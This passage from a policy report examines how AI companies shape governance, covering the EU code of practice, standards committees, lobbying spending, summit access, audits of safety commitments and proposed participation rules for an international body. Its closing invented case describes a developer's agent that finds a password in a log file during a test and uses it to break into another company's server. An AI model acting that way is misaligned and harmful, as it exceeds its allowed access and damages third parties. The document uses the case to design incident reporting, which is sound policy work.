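Meta attended the workshops and lobbied for changes, some of which the drafters made, but then refused to sign the code. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta said the code restricted innovation and Europe was on the wrong path. According to Outlook Business (2025), Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security because it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. Chinese companies had not signed by January 2026.

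The number of signatories depends on the date. Kroet counted 26 at the start of August 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Of the 11 companies that Corporate Europe Observatory says were invited to the workshops, six are on the list. Meta is missing. So are Apple, Hugging Face, SoftBank and the Finnish company Silo AI, though some of them may have had no model to which the code applied.

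Taking part therefore did not commit a company to the result. Refusing had few consequences for Meta, since it must obey the AI Act either way, but it did give up the "legal certainty" that signatories enjoy (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Meta also has no place in the taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that the signatories set up to agree on how to apply the code. Companies that sign thus keep some influence over what the rules mean in practice.

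### The committee that writes European standards

For high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, the AI Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them in a joint committee called JTC 21. Once the Commission accepts a standard, companies that follow it can presume they comply with the matching part of the law.

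Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Members are mostly unpaid for this work, which favours employers that can spare an engineer for several years. Companies reasonably reply that a standard would be useless if nobody could build products that meet it.

These figures measure companies' access to the process. Companies supply 55% of the people, but national standards bodies cast the formal votes, mostly on what the experts have drafted. Nobody seems to have compared the drafts with what individual members proposed.

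The committee also missed its original deadline in 2025. In November of that year, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI, partly because the standards were not ready. Companies that wanted more time therefore benefited from the committee's delay, and they held many of its seats. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing the standards work. This was only one of 17 interviews, and writing standards for a new technology is slow even when everyone is trying.

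### Lobbying in Brussels and Washington

Digital companies declared spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million two years earlier, according to a count of the EU's transparency register that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published in October 2025. The industry employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the European Parliament has members. These totals cover every digital subject, including competition and privacy law. The industry accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior Commission officials registered in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite.

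OpenAI and Anthropic each declared about $3 million in US federal lobbying for 2025, up from $260,000 and $280,000 respectively in 2023. Meta declared more than $26 million, a total that covers lobbying on all subjects, not only AI. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them.

The American disclosures leave out election spending, which can be much larger. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million.

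Lobbying spending shows how much companies care about a decision, but not what they asked for or whether they got it. Anthropic, for example, has lobbied for some rules that Meta has lobbied against. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, which a register of expenses would not show.

### Who was heard at the AI summits

Governments have held international AI summits at Bletchley Park in Britain (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that few civil society groups attended at Bletchley. In Paris they had places on a steering committee and in working groups, but restricted access to the main summit.

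New Delhi was more open. India put civil society sessions on the official programme and admitted the general public. But civil society groups could not attend on the day the prime minister spoke to an audience that included heads of state and company executives. Hickok and colleagues write that such groups increasingly speak on panels but still have almost no part in setting the agenda or making decisions.

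The four work for two organisations that held their own event in New Delhi, and they want a larger role for groups like theirs. Even so, their account of who could enter which room is easy to check. It does not show that executives used their better access to change a declaration. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi declaration, and a text that so many governments must accept tends to be vague whether or not companies take part. The declaration has no mechanism for tracking whether anyone keeps the voluntary commitments made in New Delhi.

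### Whether companies kept their promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments with the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Several groups have tried to track these promises.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept and to publish frameworks explaining how they would stay within those limits. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits. Twenty companies eventually signed. The table gives the results of the two most detailed audits. Their percentages are not comparable, because the first audit scored evidence of what companies had done and the second scored what their frameworks said.

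| | White House commitments | Seoul safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Wang and colleagues, August 2025 | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 |
| Companies scored | 16 | 12 |
| Basis | Companies' own disclosures up to the end of 2024 | 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Middle | Average 53% | Median 18% |
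| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a company a point only where its own publications showed that it had done what it promised. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the companies had not agreed to publish their security measures and have good reasons to keep some of them secret. Apple had also signed less than six months before the review period ended.

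Companies that signed the pledge earlier tended to score higher. This gives some support to the view that companies follow rules they helped to write, since the first seven agreed on the text and most of the others joined later. But the six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group, and they include some of the richest companies in the world. They had more staff to do the work and to write about it. No one knows how much of the work they would have done without the pledge.

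In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. In November 2025, eight of the twenty had still not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

Companies promise less in their twelve published frameworks than the Seoul text suggests. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many companies say only that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development. Some measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released, so standards could fall across the industry at once. The scores are low partly because the field is young, as Stelling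 and colleagues acknowledge. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median, so the industry could already do much better.

Companies may find vague wording more attractive as their frameworks gain legal force. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, and a promise to consider something is hard to violate.

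*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says that it often remains unclear whether companies follow their safety frameworks, and that only Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had made notable commitments to pay outsiders to check. In August 2025, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing safety information at the same time. Google, which had called the release experimental, said it was keeping its commitments.

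Companies can also change a promise before it binds them. Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. Anthropic did give a justification for a later change, in February 2026, when it dropped a promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone. He may be right, but the Seoul text made no exception for competition. If the company with the highest-scoring framework could not keep such a promise alone, other developers are unlikely to keep one either.

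The EU's code has had little visible effect so far. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of AI models for the German public sector, gave models from signatories an average of 27.6 for transparency and the others 26.3. Signatories gave better explanations of how to use their models but disclosed less about training data and energy use, probably because more of the other models were open for anyone to download. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found high and low scorers in both groups. It expected little effect yet because the code had appeared midway through the work on the index and the EU could not impose penalties.

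Until the EU's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, the AI Office's approach was "very cooperative", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in Europe. OpenAI, which had signed the code, did not report the RubyGems intrusion, though it is unclear whether the law required it to.

### Comparing what companies asked for with what they got

Researchers could test the companies' influence over the code much more thoroughly. All the drafts are public, as are some submissions. Germany's lobby register, for example, includes a paper called *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which warns of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The AI Office has the participants' written comments and could release them, along with any minutes of the developers' workshops.

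Researchers would list every change that each participant requested and check whether the next draft made it. They could then compare the success rate of requests made only by companies with that of requests made only by civil society groups. A higher rate for companies would not by itself prove capture, because companies may have found more real mistakes. To account for this, independent engineers could read each request without knowing who made it and judge whether it would make the rule more workable or only weaker.

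If the drafters mostly accepted requests of the first kind, the workshops worked as supporters of company participation say they should. A difference between the closed workshops and the open meetings would be the most informative result. If requests that merely weakened a rule succeeded only in the workshops, private access would be the likely reason.

The AI Office could also find out whether taking part makes companies more likely to comply. Mätzler writes that the Office expects every developer to sign the code or meet the requirements of its three chapters in some other way, so it should soon have comparable answers from signatories and from non-signatories like Meta. It could compare companies that attended the workshops with companies of similar size that signed the finished text without attending. If those that attended followed the code more closely, that would be the first direct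 evidence for Bremmer and Suleyman's claim.

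## Rules that could keep the benefits and limit capture

The AI Office would need a year or two to make that comparison, and governments are already deciding how companies take part. Some researchers propose giving companies defined roles while public authorities keep control. They accept that rule-makers need the companies' knowledge, but they don't think a company should decide on behalf of the public. Whether this works depends on easily neglected details, such as who sees a draft first and who pays the staff.

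### What New York University and Brookings propose

*Tech at the Table*, which the NYU Center on International Cooperation published on 16 September 2026, observes that companies already take part in international AI governance without a defined role. Governments seldom decide in advance which companies may join, why, what happens to their input and what they are accountable for. The paper explores ways to draw on companies' knowledge without letting their wealth determine their access and influence.

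In the paper's survey of 32 private-sector actors, more respondents agreed than disagreed that stronger compulsory accountability would improve outcomes for both their own organisation and the public. The paper calls those who agreed a plurality, so they may have been less than half.

The paper acknowledges that the sample is too small to establish what business as a whole thinks. If 13 of the 32 companies (41%) had given a particular answer, the margin of error would be about 17 points either way, even in a random sample. Companies that agree to answer a university's questions about accountability probably also favor accountability more than most companies do. And because only a few companies build frontier models, most of the 32 were probably other kinds of business, some of which would gain from stricter duties on their AI suppliers. The survey still shows that not all companies oppose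 binding rules, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google would accept.

The paper proposes three principles. The first, role-based participation, ties a company's access to a particular job. For example, an engineer who comes to explain how a test works would have no reason to stay while governments discuss penalties. The second, independently assessable reporting, requires that outsiders be able to check what a company reports. A company could meet this standard by giving the number of attacks its testers tried, their methods and the results, but not by merely stating that a model "resists misuse". The third, structural accountability, means settling access and responsibilities in advance instead of relying on goodwill at each meeting.

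Nur Laiq writes in the Center on International Cooperation's *Governing the Machine* that the UN will need "strict transparency and conflict-of-interest rules" to keep cooperation with technology companies from turning into capture.

Brookings would accept the companies' Evian offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the result is enforceable. Without enforcement, it argues, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

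A body needs to meet both conditions. One that met only the first could produce a well-balanced text that companies ignored, while one that met only the second would have governments enforcing rules that companies had written for themselves. The second condition is much harder to meet. Blacklisting by the Financial Action Task Force hurts a country because banks everywhere need to deal with one another. The nearest equivalent in AI would be for countries to keep uncertified models off their markets, which would work only if some large markets took part.

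### Where companies should sit, speak and stay away

The table applies the idea of defined roles to five functions of a governance body.

| Function | What companies could do | What they should stay out of |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Sit on drafting groups, try out tests, object in writing | The vote that adopts a standard |
| Incident reports | Report, correct factual errors, receive warnings | Competitors' full reports |
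| Inspection | Host inspectors and point out trade secrets | Choosing inspectors or inspecting rivals |
| Decisions on rules and breaches | Speak at an open hearing | The discussion afterwards and the vote |
| Appeals | Bring a case and argue it | Judging cases or appointing the judges |

Medicine has a good working model for setting technical standards. Regulators and drug industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 1990 to agree on how companies should test medicines. The ICH had 25 members and 43 observers in June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). Industry associations are among the members, and their experts help draft the guidelines. The members try to reach consensus, but if they fail, only the regulators vote on whether to adopt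 a guideline, according to a presentation from the Pan American Health Organization.

The ICH is good evidence that an industry will supply experts for decades without getting the final vote. But drug companies cannot sell a drug without regulators' approval, so they would probably take part on almost any terms. Helping with the drafting also gives them influence. In 1998, the ICH set the longest routine toxicity test in non-rodents at nine months. American regulators had usually wanted twelve months and European regulators six. The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in 2002 that changes of this kind had loosened safety testing to the industry's benefit.

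Funders can also influence a standard. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes dividing the work of Hassabis's standards body into three separately funded parts. Only funders outside the industry would pay to define what counts as "safe" or "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and independent institutions, such as the research organisation RAND, would evaluate the models. This puts industry money where it can probably do the least harm. But a company that builds the tools has some say in what evaluators can measure, so evaluators should be free to use other tools.

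Inspectors need reliable access. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. They propose multi-year agreements that combine funding and access and also cover models used only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either the funding or the access. Engineers from rival developers would make knowledgeable inspectors, but they would learn secrets their employers could use. The body should hire its own inspectors and keep what they see confidential, much as happens under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

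Companies could answer questions at an open hearing and then leave before governments decide on a rule. Delegates might then agree on an amendment that can't be implemented, so the body's technical staff should stay in the room. A major amendment should go back to a short public hearing so that delegates don't have to ask a company for advice in private.

Appeals are necessary because tests can be wrong. Nobody who recently worked for a developer or who ran the test should judge an appeal. An order against releasing a model could reasonably stay in force during the appeal, since a developer could otherwise appeal a correct order just to keep selling. But a faulty test could ruin a good product if the appeal took a year, so a ruling should be required within 30 days. Small developers should also be able to appeal against a standard that unfairly favours a rival's product, which would spare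 them a court case as long as Hydrolevel's.

### What votes would be worth

Some governments may still want to give companies votes. Suppose a body has 100 votes and needs two-thirds to pass a rule, so 67 votes pass it and 34 block it. If companies together hold 25 votes, they need only nine more votes to block a rule, compared with 24 more if they hold 10.

| Company votes | State votes needed to help companies block | State votes needed to pass a rule companies oppose | State votes needed to pass a rule companies support |
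|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 (states acting alone) | 67 of 100 (67%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |
| 10 | 24 | 67 of 90 (74%) | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| 25 | 9 | 67 of 75 (89%) | 42 of 75 (56%) |
| 34 | 0 | Impossible | 33 of 66 (50%) |

If all 25 companies vote together, a rule they oppose needs the support of almost nine in ten states, while a rule they support needs little more than half. If 15 companies opposed a rule and 10 supported it, the opponents would need 19 states to join them to block it. At the International Labour Organization, employers hold a quarter of the votes and workers balance them with another quarter, but an AI body would have no obvious counterweight to the companies.

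Requiring companies to abstain or recuse themselves may not help if the treaty sets the voting threshold as a share of all votes. Suppose passing a rule takes 67 of all 100 votes, and companies hold 25. If the companies don't vote, the rule still needs 67 of the remaining 75, so nine states can block it, just as if every company had voted no. If the treaty instead requires two-thirds of the votes cast, 50 of the 75 can pass the rule and blocking it takes 26. A minimum attendance rule would then stop a handful of states from deciding for everyone.

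If the body required consensus, these calculations would not matter, because one government friendly to the companies could block a rule. The ICH avoids this by voting when members cannot reach consensus, and a deadline for reaching it would prevent delay.

### Who sees what, and when

The body should release each draft to everyone at the same moment and count the time to comply from that date, so that members don't get a head start. Companies could still get an early copy from a friendly government, especially if their staff sat in its delegation, so governments should keep company employees out of delegations. Early publication also makes it harder for governments to compromise, because they have to do it in public, and lets developers learn what the tests will look for. The body could reduce the second problem by publishing the standard but keeping the test questions secret, as Hassabis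 suggested.

Only the body's independent staff should read what companies submit about their models, so that companies can disclose secrets to the body without revealing them to rivals. Under a similar rule in California, the state's Office of Emergency Services must limit access to reports on the internal use of frontier models to staff with a specific need to see them, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.

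But secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. CalMatters (2025) reports that Californians cannot get incident reports through public records requests. The office will share them with the legislature and the governor, but those copies may leave out what companies call trade secrets. In an international body, the staff should decide what counts as a secret. Nguyen and colleagues suggest setting three levels of access from the start: public ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They warn that secrecy tends to spread if nobody defines its limits. Protecting the data would also be expensive, because a body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies.

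Companies may still get their way in private meetings. Participants at a Geneva workshop concluded that international AI forums had failed to show how outside contributions shaped their results, according to the Global Network Initiative. A public log could list each meeting between the body's staff and a company, with the names, subject and any documents. The body should also publish each request to change a draft, who made it, whether the drafters accepted it and why. Outsiders could then check whether requests made in closed workshops succeeded more often than other requests.

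Companies could avoid the log by lobbying national governments instead. To prevent this, members would have to log their own contacts about drafts, which many would resist. Engineers might also be less frank about a weakness in their models if the meeting were public knowledge, so the log should give the subject of each meeting but not the technical details.

### Money, jobs and conflicts of interest

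Recusal is still useful for expert advisers, who have no vote but may have a stake in a particular case. The UN's Scientific Panel requires disclosure, but disclosure alone does not remove anyone from a discussion. An adviser whose employer is under review should leave before the discussion starts. The body's ethics officer should decide who leaves, because advisers may define their own conflicts too narrowly.

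Advisers could evade the rule by trading favours. A Google adviser might go easy on OpenAI in March, expecting OpenAI's adviser to do the same for Google in June. The safest option is to exclude all developers' employees from individual cases, but this would also exclude people who could spot a technical mistake. The company under review can partly make up for the lost expertise by submitting a written statement.

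A body that relies on donations has to keep its donors happy. If three developers gave $60 million of its $100 million annual budget, they could force it to dismiss staff by withholding their money after a harsh report. A compulsory levy, collected by governments and fixed for five years, would raise the same amount without giving the companies this power. Companies might still channel extra money through associations, universities or foundations, so the body should ask its partners who funds them. The main drawback is political, since governments unwilling to legislate for a levy would have to pay from their own budgets.

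Evaluators may be lenient with a company they hope to join. A waiting period before they can work in the industry reduces the temptation. If the body had 60 evaluators who stayed for three years on average, about 20 would leave each year. Paying each of them $200,000 to stay out of the industry for a year would cost about $4 million a year. Some could get around the restriction by working for a consultancy or an investor with ties to a developer, so it should cover those jobs as well.

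A strict ban could also deter good people from joining. Nguyen and colleagues consider skilled evaluators the body's scarcest resource and want to make evaluation a stable career, with scholarships for people who commit to public service. A softer rule would be enough for people joining from industry. An engineer from Anthropic, for example, could be required to sell any shares in the company and stay away from its models for a year. A body that hired nobody from the industry might have few staff who had ever trained a large model.

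Campaigners and independent researchers often cannot afford to attend. The researcher Nanjira Sambuli wrote in Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021) that technology governance had around 600 soft-law arrangements, and that just deciding which to join could be a full-time job. CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and the Global Network Initiative (CCG and GNI, 2026) asked the UN's Global Dialogue to set aside money for building AI skills among governments and civic groups in developing countries. Funding twelve places at $150,000 each would cost $1.8 million a year, a small sum for a body that would otherwise hear mostly from companies.

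Sambuli warns that groups funded by companies are unlikely to oppose their funders firmly. The Global Network Initiative has technology companies among its members. Applicants for paid places should therefore disclose their donors, and civil society groups should choose which applicants get the places, since an organiser might prefer large, polite charities. Groups could also come to depend on the body's money and hesitate to criticise it. Non-renewable terms would help, though each new group would need time to learn the subject.

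### Which companies to include

If a body invites the best-known developers, they can write rules that suit large American companies with closed models. Objective membership criteria seem fairer, but they can leave out major developers when the necessary data isn't public. California's safety law defines a frontier developer by the computing power it uses in training, and a "large" frontier developer by its revenue as well. In late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to meet the frontier definition, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Google and Anthropic were missing, presumably because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use. To apply objective criteria, a body would need companies' confidential figures or its own tests of what models can do.

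The body would also need to include companies below the threshold. A technical committee with 12 company places might give four to developers of the most capable models, three to developers of open-weight models (which users can download), three to small developers and two to large users such as banks or hospitals. It could limit each country to four places and choose companies within each group by lot every two years.

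Open-weight developers need seats on the body because some rules affect them differently. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that Cohere and several large Silicon Valley companies signed a letter asking for targeted rules against distillation instead of restrictions on open models. Companies with only closed models would have less reason to distinguish between the two. 李 reports fears that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could leave open-model developers with little say in setting standards.

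Few companies outside the United States and China build advanced models, so finding developers from other countries may be difficult. The two countries hold 90% of the world's computing power, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Fortune. If the body reserved frontier seats for other countries, Cohere and Mistral could hold them almost permanently. Drawing lots from a wider group, including companies that adapt other developers' models, would give more countries a chance at a seat, but some of the companies chosen would know less about frontier training.

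Large companies could try to fill several categories. Google, for instance, offers both downloadable and closed models and owns part of Anthropic. The body should allow one place per corporate group and count large shareholdings as links between companies. It should also pay the expenses of small developers, which may win a place but be unable to spare an engineer. These rules would make selection slower and more open to dispute than a list of invitations, but they would address much of Cohere's complaint about who gets to take part.

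### Review dates

Any of these arrangements could become outdated or favour companies too much. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, warns that new institutions are hard to change and that early choices limit later ones. California's law allows some revision. The state's technology department may advise legislators on changing which developers the law covers, according to an analysis from the California State Assembly. The old definition stays in force until the legislature acts.

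An expiry date on companies' roles would be a stronger limit. Suppose 100 states vote and changes need a two-thirds majority. If companies keep their roles until the states remove them, 34 states can block removal, whereas if the roles expire after three years unless renewed, 34 states can end them by blocking renewal. Renewal might become a formality, or companies might threaten to withdraw their experts just before the vote. An independent review six months beforehand would give governments time to find replacements. But a company may not lend its best engineers to a committee that might soon close.

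### One incident, from report to rule

This invented case shows how the rules would work together in a body where 100 states vote and companies do not. During a test, developer A's agent finds a working password in a log file and uses it to enter another company's server.

| Day | What happens | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A discovers the break-in | A stops the test and saves its records |
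| 5 | A's national regulator receives a report and sends it to the body | A writes the report |
| 8 | The body's staff warn developers about passwords in log files, without naming A | All developers receive the same warning at once |
| 45 | The staff finish questioning A and the victim | A may correct facts but not edit the findings |
| 60 | The body publishes a summary and a draft rule against keeping working passwords in test systems | Everyone sees the draft at the same time |
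| 120 | Public comments close | Companies, researchers and victims have all had the chance to comment |
| 150 | States hold a hearing and vote | Companies speak, then leave |
| 160 | The body publishes the rule and its reply to each comment | Any developer may appeal |

The first deadline follows the EU's code of practice, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. California usually allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. European officials could therefore learn of a break-in ten days before Californian officials learn of the same one. A common deadline would be one of the easier things for an international body to agree on.

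A might hesitate to report an incident for fear of punishment. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The commentary also explains that the relevant records are often scattered and easily lost, so A has to save them before it knows how serious the incident was.

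The warning on day 8 is the most urgent step, since other developers may have the same weakness and cannot wait five months for a rule. It must be specific enough for them to fix the problem but not so specific that it helps attackers. California's system informs outsiders much more slowly. The state's first yearly summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, a year after the law took effect, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

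Rivalry between companies would probably show up during the comment period. A large competitor might ask the body to require a monitoring system that it already owns, while a small developer might object that the system would cost more than its whole testing budget. The staff could ask both for evidence and consider whether deleting old passwords would prevent the same break-in. The published replies would show who had asked for the expensive system and whether the body had required it. If A persuaded its home government to oppose the rule, that government would need 33 others to join it in blocking the rule.

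None of this would happen if A told nobody about the break-in, so the body should also accept reports from victims, outside researchers and A's own employees, and start the same process if one of them tells it first.
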